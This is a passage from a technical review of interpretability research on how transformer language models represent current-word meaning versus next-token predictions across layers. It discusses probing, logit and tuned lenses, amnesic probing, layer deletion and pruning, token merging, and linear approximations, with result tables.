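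They then tested both averages in three ways. They compared the cosine similarities between words with human ratings of how similar or related the words are, and compared the pattern of similarities with brain recordings. They also trained linear classifiers to predict properties that people had listed for 638 concepts, such as being round or growing on trees. The table gives the best score and the layer it came from.

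| Test | Before the word | Layer | After the word | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness (WordSim353) | 0.25 | 23 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Similarity (WordSim353) | 0.44 | 23 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Similarity (SimLex-999) | 0.12 | 3 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Relatedness (MEN) | 0.41 | 23 | 0.73 | 6 |
| Brain recordings (fMRI) | 0.63 | 23 | 0.67 | 14 |
| Listed properties (F1) | 0.38 | 23 | 0.46 | 21 |

The first four rows are rank correlations. The brain score is the share of correct matches, with 0.5 expected by chance.

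The hidden state at a word matches human ratings best in the first third of the layers, while the hidden state just before the word usually matches them best at layer 23. SimLex-999 is the exception, but its correlation of 0.12 is too low for its best layer to matter. Thus, as the explanation predicts, information about the current word's meaning declines while information about the next word's meaning rises.

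Similarity scores measured after the word hold up until layer 23 and then drop sharply at layer 24. A shift to the next word can explain only part of this drop. If it were the whole reason, scores measured before the word should be highest at layer 24, where GPT-2 makes its prediction, but they mostly peak one layer earlier. The most likely additional cause is the geometry of GPT-2's last layer, where Ethayarajh found an average cosine similarity of almost 1 between random words. Derby and colleagues used raw similarities, so the drop probably exaggerates how much meaning is lost.

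The property classifiers' results also suggest that the old content is not erased. Even at the word itself, the classifiers did best in layers 21 to 23, well after similarity scores had peaked. One would expect this if next-token content outweighed the old content without cancelling it.

However, the classifiers may also have succeeded because an average over hundreds of sentences includes the model's predictions of words that often follow *apple*, such as *pie*, *juice* and *tree*. A classifier could infer from these that apples are edible. Tikhomirova and Wulff's averages over 50 sentences have the same problem, so their late-layer scores may overstate how much word meaning a single state retains.

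Derby and colleagues found a similar reversal in an older recurrent model with two layers. On MEN, the upper layer did better than the lower one before the model read the word (0.42 against 0.35) and worse afterwards (0.54 against 0.64). Being close to the output seems to be enough to cause some shift, even though the upper layer of a recurrent model isn't used only for prediction, since its state also carries over to the next position.

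### Facts that the next token does not need

A fact can be relevant to a prompt without being the next token. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, tested Llama models on the chemical elements with prompts that differ in this way. In a prompt such as "The group of Mg is", the element's group in the periodic table should come next. After a question such as "What is the group of Mg?", the answer usually starts with a word like *The*, and the group comes a few tokens later.

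Linear regressions were trained to predict an element's group from the state at the prompt's last token. In the late layers, R² was much lower for questions than for the other prompts, and the gap widened with depth. The drop was larger in smaller models. Another regression was trained to predict the group from prompts about the element's atomic number. Up to the intermediate layers, it predicted the group as well as a regression trained on prompts about the group itself, but in the later layers it did much worse.

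The late decline therefore depends on the next token as well as on depth. After a question, the model still needs the group to finish its answer, but attention can retrieve it later from an intermediate layer. This also explains Llama 2's late peak at a colon that called for the meaning of *bank*, where the meaning was the next token.

Lei and Cooper describe the drop in R² after questions as "intentional discarding" of the fact, but R² could drop just because the fact became harder to extract. They also tested numerical facts at the end of a prompt, not the meaning of a word at its own position.

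### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the last steps of the model to the state after layer ℓ:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)})=W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary without training a probe. When Lei and Cooper applied this method to Llama 3 8B with a prompt about the atomic number of magnesium, the answer *12* entered the top 50 only in the later layers. Their regressions could recover such numbers from intermediate layers, so a state can contain a fact well before the unembedding can decode it.

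The logit lens is unreliable in early layers because they may represent information differently from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by first applying a linear map, $A_\ell h^{(\ell)}+b_\ell$, trained to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with only about a third of its final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early guesses, so Gupta and colleagues call the process "guess-then-refine".

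The words that a model eventually predicted first reached the top rank at very different layers. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. For three-token facts in Pythia, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

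The early appearance of determiners is only weak evidence that the model has already computed its prediction. If the lens outputs a very frequent token at most positions, it will be right early whenever the final prediction happens to be that token. The late appearance of content words is more informative, since a frequency-based guess would rarely be right for them.

Gupta and colleagues checked that the lens wasn't causing the bias towards frequent tokens. They trained versions of the lens that updated up to a thousand times less often on the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early guesses. In another test, which didn't use the lens, they took the state at the answer position of a sentiment task and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still chose A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but answered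 "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late one.

These results show how the prediction of the next token develops, but they show little about what happens to information about the current word. A state could yield *the* as the top prediction and still contain all the model's information about *walked*.

### Where the shift begins

The argument from the next-token objective strictly applies only to the final layer's state. Whether it extends to the last fifth or third of the layers depends on how deep in the network later positions keep using a word's state.

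Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested two interventions on prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from May is". One shifted the state at the starting month towards that of another month. The other shifted the state at the last token towards the average state for prompts with a different answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, shifting the starting month's state worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the last token's state worked mainly in the last third.

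By the last third of the layers, the last position has probably already collected the information it needs from the month, so preserving the word in the month's own state does little to help the prediction. Haim and McNamee acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task. In longer texts, later positions might continue to use a word's state in deeper layers.

Their work also suggests that cosine similarity near the output reflects how similar the model's next-token predictions are. They compared the angles between the states of different tokens with how much the tokens' predicted distributions differed. The two were unrelated in early layers, but in the last third of the layers, smaller angles went with more similar predictions. Two uses of *bank* with different senses can therefore move closer together in late layers because similar words are likely to follow them. This would help explain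 why the senses of ambiguous words converge again in the final layers.

Changing the direction of the state in the last third of the layers was enough to change the prediction, while changing its length had no effect. Haim and McNamee suggest that the length controls the prediction's confidence. But all three models rescale the final state before the unembedding, so its length at the last layer can hardly affect the prediction.

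Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for the shift in the weights of sparse autoencoders, without running any text through the model. They compared the direction that activates each feature with the model's input embeddings to find which tokens activate it. They then compared the direction it adds to the residual stream with the unembedding to find which next tokens it promotes. They counted a feature as tied to the input or the output if its top tokens were similar and its effect was concentrated on few tokens.

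In Llama 3.1 8B, features tied to input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third. Features tied to output tokens were almost absent at the start but made up more than half of all features at the last layer. Liu and Deng checked the output features by switching off individual ones in this model and in Gemma 2 9B. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, switching off an output feature changed the score of the expected token more than switching off a comparable feature that the test had not selected.

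Gemma 2 gave a U-shaped curve for both comparisons, with the most token-like features in the first and last layers. Gemma 2 ties its input and output embeddings, so a feature that matches *dog* in one matrix also matches it in the other. The curve therefore can't show whether a late feature recognizes the current token or predicts the next one. The evidence for a shift from recognizing to predicting comes from Llama.

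Li and Subramani's linear probe still usually identifies the current word at the last layer of the same model, even though the input features have disappeared. Later layers may store the word in a form that no longer resembles its embedding, which the comparison would miss.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, place the change much later. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a lens that takes later positions into account. For each layer they calculated the average effect of a small change in a state on the final states at the same position and all later ones:

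$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

They then applied the unembedding to $J_\ell h^{(\ell)}$. The result ranks the words that a state tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

In one test, a model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through *crookedly*, the lens's top words in intermediate layers included *orange*, *lemon* and *fruit*. In the last few layers, the top word was *edly*, the next piece of *crookedly*. Across many texts, abstract content that persisted from token to token appeared between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. After that, the top words closely matched the model's next token.

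Part of this switch follows from the method. A state after the last layer can't affect later positions, so the lens there becomes the ordinary unembedding and can show only the next token. How suddenly the switch happens is still an empirical finding, but the 92 percent mark is approximate because Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers. The words the lens picks out account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the states, so the lens can't show what happens to most of a layer's content.

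| Study | What changes | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Deng | Features tied to input tokens almost disappear | 0.33 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Predicted nouns and verbs first reach the top rank | about 0.6 |
| Haim and McNamee | The last token becomes the effective place to intervene | about 0.67 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Abstract content gives way to the next token | about 0.92 |

These depths may be compatible, since next-token information could build up over the last third of the layers while other content remains almost until the end. The calendar task can't distinguish the two kinds of content because its answer is also the next token, unlike in the citrus test. The studies also used different models, and nobody has yet applied all four methods to any one of them.

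### What the objective predicts for inflection

Li and Subramani suggest that models retain inflection because it constrains how a sentence can be worded. In the final state, this is a reason to retain only inflection that affects the next token. For example, *are* is more likely than *is* after *dogs*, and *than* often follows *bigger*. But much the same words can follow *walk* and *walked*. Tense matters for later verbs, and the model can retrieve it from earlier layers when predicting them.

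Under this objective, information about a noun's number should therefore last into later layers than information about a verb's tense. Li and Subramani average their accuracies for plurals and past forms over layers, so their results don't show whether this happens. Part of speech should also last, since nouns and verbs are followed by very different text, and all eight of Li and Subramani's English labels depend on part of speech.

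Probes could also still detect inflection in the last layers even if training for next-token prediction did nothing to preserve it. The residual stream keeps inflection by default, and probes have far more training examples per inflection than per dictionary word.

Voita and colleagues provide a possible counterexample. In a two-dimensional plot of their next-token model's states, occurrences of *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* became mixed in the upper layers. However, this mixing is poor evidence that information about tense and number is missing, because the four words also became mixed in the translation encoder, and translating them requires that information.

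Lens results are also inconclusive. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word *past* never appeared in the lens output. The word did appear when they asked Claude when the events took place. A model can evidently use tense without representing it in a form that the lens detects.

### What the objective predicts for encoders

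An encoder like BERT has to restore the token at the same position, not predict the next one. Its late layers should therefore keep the current word's meaning better than a decoder's do. Tikhomirova and Wulff's raw R² scores are consistent with this, since late layers were often the best in encoders but almost never in decoders. BERT Large's late peak for word senses is also consistent with this.

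The prediction about word identity is less well supported. The masked-token model in the 2019 comparison recovered the current token in its top layers, but in Li and Subramani's tests, BERT Base's accuracy on word identity kept falling up to the last layer.

Differences between the tests may explain some of the conflict. Voita and colleagues used only the most frequent tokens, while Li and Subramani's data include many rare words. BERT also has a small extra network between its last layer and its output scores, so it can finish restoring the token in that network.

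BERT's training also puts only weak pressure on the model to reproduce visible words. It scores only 15 percent of tokens and leaves a tenth of those unchanged, so the model has to reproduce fewer than 2 percent of the words that appear in their original form in its input. The input doesn't mark which ones, so training somewhat favors keeping them all identifiable, but far less than if it scored every word.

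DeBERTa V3, like ELECTRA, was trained to detect substituted tokens, so its final state only has to support a yes-or-no answer and has even less need to preserve word identity. Its accuracy on word identity is well below BERT's. In ELECTRA, however, the influence of word identity on similarity rises again towards the last layer. The training objective alone doesn't explain this difference, since both encoders were trained on the same task, but the two studies also measured different things.

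## Experiments that remove, swap or approximate layers

A probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, if a state encodes tense along one direction and every later weight matrix maps that direction to zero, the probe will read the tense perfectly even though it has no effect on the output.

To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it and measure the effect on its predictions. They remove a property from a state, delete or reorder layers, or merge the states of several tokens. In a related method, they replace a stretch of layers with a simple formula and check whether the answer stays the same. These experiments show that how much a layer matters for the output is largely separate from how readable its state is, but few of them test word meaning directly.

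### Removing one property from a state

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's states and measured how well it could still predict words. They first trained a linear classifier with weights *W* to predict a property such as part of speech. They then projected each state onto the directions that this classifier ignores:

$$h' = Ph,\qquad WP=0$$

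A new classifier may still find the property along other directions, so they repeated the step until classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Any damage to a state can hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results for BERT Base at its last layer, in percent. Before removal, word accuracy was about 94 percent.

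| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency label | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes detect phrase boundaries well, yet removing this information from BERT's final layer did not hurt its predictions at all. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers, but its last step doesn't need them. They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. They compared only six properties, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that probes can detect information the last step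 doesn't need.

The 94 percent accuracy is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, accuracy started at 57 percent and the overall pattern was similar.

The larger effects in the table are much less reliable. Removing the dependency labels took away 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT Base's states, which would make almost any prediction much worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for the first three properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them.

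They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average state and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Both methods removed at most 45 directions, and removing that many at random left word accuracy almost unchanged. With dependency labels removed, word accuracy was now 79 percent for mean projection and 87 percent for LEACE. BERT uses these properties, but far less than the original figures suggest.

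BERT's last step probably uses some inflectional information. In the new figures, removing detailed part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy to 65 or 71 percent, depending on the method, while removing coarse tags reduced it to 87 or 90 percent. Unlike the coarse tags, the detailed ones distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from base verbs. They also make other distinctions, so inflection may not explain the whole difference.

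Elazar and colleagues had also removed coarse part of speech from one layer at a time. When words were visible, probes could read it with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but removing it harmed the model most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points more than random removal did. When words were masked, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the property accurately only in the upper layers. So a flat profile like the one for inflection doesn't show that a model uses the property equally at every layer.

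Later layers can also rebuild information that an experimenter removes. When the words were visible to the model, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from deeper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, so the state may still identify the word well enough for later layers to work out its part of speech again.

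### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and, in separate runs, swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions.

That range applies to the middle layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

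A model can still work after a layer is deleted because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Deleting layer *k* removes one contribution and slightly changes the input to every later layer. If layer *k* adds little, or if other layers add much the same thing, the final state hardly changes. Deleting the first layer does more damage because every other layer depends on it and none of them was trained to work on raw embeddings.

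Probes can often read word meaning best from these same middle layers. This is consistent with the deletion results because a probe on layer 15 has access to everything in the residual stream at that point, while deleting layer 15 removes only what that layer added. The states after layers 14 and 16 may contain nearly the same information about the word.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on five families of decoders and proposed that a decoder works in four stages. Some of the evidence is measured and some of it is interpretation:

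| Stage | What they measured | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention favours nearby tokens | Early layers join tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Probes for word sense peak near the middle, while next-token predictions are still uncertain | Middle layers build features that later layers will use |
| Prediction ensembling | From the middle on, predictions get closer to the final one and more neurons promote particular tokens | Many neurons jointly turn features into a prediction |
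| Residual sharpening | Near the end, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them | The last layers remove obsolete features |

In the first stage, an attention head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a word such as *refurbishments* to its last piece. This is direct evidence of one mechanism for joining tokens, but it doesn't show that joining tokens is the main function of the early layers.

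The evidence for the second stage comes from linear probes that Lad and colleagues trained on the word-in-context task. The probes' accuracy rose across the layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. This result agrees with most of the probe studies but, like them, doesn't establish that later layers use the information.

Evidence for the third and fourth stages comes from classifying neurons by their weights. Lad and colleagues used the unembedding to find which next tokens each feed-forward neuron promotes or suppresses. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens become common around the middle layers and are densest about 85 percent of the way through the model. After that, suppressing neurons are more common.

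Lad and colleagues tested whether such neurons work together by training probes to predict from the neurons' activity whether the next token would end in *-ing*. Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction. This is consistent with the neurons working as an ensemble, but any group of partly independent clues would give the same result.

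The fourth stage matters most for the late decline in word meaning, but the evidence for it is the most indirect. A suppressing neuron lowers the scores of certain next tokens, which isn't the same as removing information about the current word. In another test, running blocks from the second half of a model twice made its predictions more confident. This shows that late layers sharpen the prediction, but they could do so without removing any information about *walked* from the state. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and note that one layer may take part in several.

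### Important layers with little readable meaning

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B to compare their effect on the current prediction with their effect on later positions. When they skipped a layer at all positions, layers in the second half were about as important for the current prediction as earlier layers. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions, however, had almost no effect on later ones, except for a few layers at the very top.

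In "She walked the dog home", a late layer at *walked* might determine how likely *the* is compared with *to*, even if later positions hardly use that layer's output. The experiment therefore supports the argument that the training objective puts little pressure on late layers to keep the current word's meaning readable. It also places the turning point near the middle, earlier than Haim and McNamee's calendar task did.

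Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the state it was added to. A negative similarity means that the layer cancels part of that state. Layers in much of the first half did this, while layers from the middle onwards mostly strengthened what was already present. This is hard to reconcile with a last stage devoted to removing obsolete features. However, the similarity could still be positive if a layer did both, for instance by adding a lot to the predicted token and cancelling a little of the current word.

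Most of these measurements use only ten mathematical problems, and the effects on later computation are maximums across them, not averages. Taking the maximum is a sensible way to detect rare uses of a layer, but ten problems could easily miss some. Later positions might use deeper states in a novel or a long conversation.

### Pruning the deep layers

Engineers delete layers so that models need fewer computing resources to run, and their results show which abilities depend on depth. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) deleted the block of *n* layers that changed the last token's state least, measured by the angle between the states before and after the block, then repaired the model with a little further training. The blocks that changed the state least were usually deep in the network, but they almost never included the last layer,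 which changed it a great deal.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until about half of their layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35 percent of layers removed for Mistral 7B and about 20 percent for the Qwen models. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by contrast, any amount of pruning harmed performance.

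More recent studies suggest that this exception is the more important finding. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B sharply lowers scores on GSM8K. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers the original models had written. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on tests with fixed answer options, but only 63 percent on tasks where it had to write the answer.

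Even after Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, the models didn't regain their original accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning, and Mistral's reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 percent.

Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama caused many errors even when Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Small errors adding up over a long answer can't explain this result, although they can matter in longer solutions. If every token in a 200-token solution had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole solution would be right only 13 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing layer 23 made the model lose track of parentheses in computer code.

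Deleting a single layer usually left summaries of news articles about as good, so the models evidently retained much of their reading comprehension. But none of these tests isolates word meaning. A model with badly damaged predictions can often still answer a multiple-choice question correctly, because the right option only has to score higher than a few others.

### Merging tokens into words and phrases

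If a model has combined the pieces of a word or phrase into one meaning by some layer, a single state should be able to replace their separate states there. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* with constituent-aware pooling. At a chosen layer, they merged the states of all tokens in a word, or in a phrase identified by a parser, and passed the shorter sequence to the remaining layers.

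The experiments covered decoders from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B on three tasks: naming a word from its definition, giving a synonym, and giving a more general term. They used only examples that the model had previously answered correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the definition task when the states within each word were averaged.

| Model | 1% of depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
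|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Merging usually did less harm in deeper layers, but it did not suddenly become safe at any single layer. Merging whole phrases caused sharp losses on synonyms and general terms. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose meaning gradually across many layers, because the training objective rewards them for keeping tokens separate until late.

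The conclusion is plausible, but the small losses from merging states in the top layers don't show that composition is complete there. If later positions hardly use deep states, as Csordás and colleagues found, merging those states will do little harm whether or not they contain a composed meaning. At the last layer, the next prediction depends only on the final token's state.

Two of the control experiments also provide weaker support than Aljaafari and colleagues suggest. Merging random groups of tokens did more harm than merging the tokens of real words, which they take as evidence that the losses reflect linguistic structure. In Llama 3 3B, for example, accuracy after merging at a quarter of the depth was 69 percent for words and 39 percent for random groups. But this difference could equally mean that the model already treats the pieces of a word as a unit to some extent.

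In the other control, they copied each merged state back to its original positions, so that the sequence kept its length. Llama's accuracy fell to 3 percent. They attribute this to the loss of details about individual tokens, but ordinary merging, which loses the same details, left accuracy at 69 percent. The extra damage must come from the repeated states, which would never occur in normal use. Unfamiliar input may therefore also explain part of the losses from ordinary merging.

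### Replacing many layers with one matrix

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) asked whether a single matrix could replace most of a model's layers. They mainly used GPT-J, a decoder with 28 layers, and word pairs that share a relation, such as a noun and its plural.

Take a prompt that shows several singular nouns with their plurals and then gives *dog*. Let *s* be the state at *dog* in one of layers 3 to 9, and *o* the final-layer state from which the model predicts *dogs*. Between them lie about twenty layers of attention and feed-forward computation. Xia and Kalita calculated how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Averaged over eight examples of the relation, these derivatives form a matrix *W*. They compared two approximations for new words:

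$$\tilde o = Ws \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde o=\beta Ws+b$$

Here *b* is a constant vector for the relation and β is a scaling factor. An approximation succeeds if it leads to the same top token as the full model.

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

The other relations cover word meaning and general knowledge, such as the typical colour of a thing. In tests of Llama 7B in several languages, the matrix alone matched the model's answer for colours in 19 percent of cases, and the matrix with the constant matched it in 70 percent. Adding a constant to *s* without a matrix gave 45 percent. The gap was much smaller for plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, with 56 percent for the matrix alone and 68 percent with the constant.

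A likely reason is that colour questions have few possible answers. The same constant can make *green*, *white* and *yellow* more likely for every object, and one of them will often be right by chance. This doesn't work for plurals, because every noun has a different plural. The matrix has to carry over which noun it is, and the answer usually resembles the noun closely. The gap between 90 and 40 percent may therefore reflect how similar the answers are to the question words as much as any difference between grammar and meaning. The 14 morphological relations also cover both derivation and inflection.

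For regular changes of form, at least, one fixed matrix seems able to do most of what the later layers do. This describes how information travels from the noun to the answer, and doesn't show that the noun's inflection stays readable in its own state up to the last layer.

*W* is also only an approximation of the model's computation. Because its derivatives come from the model itself, *W* is more informative than a probe trained from outside, but Xia and Kalita did not test whether the match reflects cause and effect. They rely on earlier work in which a match and a causal effect occurred together. A direct test would use *W* to find a change to the state at *dog* that should produce *cats*, make that change in the model, and check whether it then writes *cats*.
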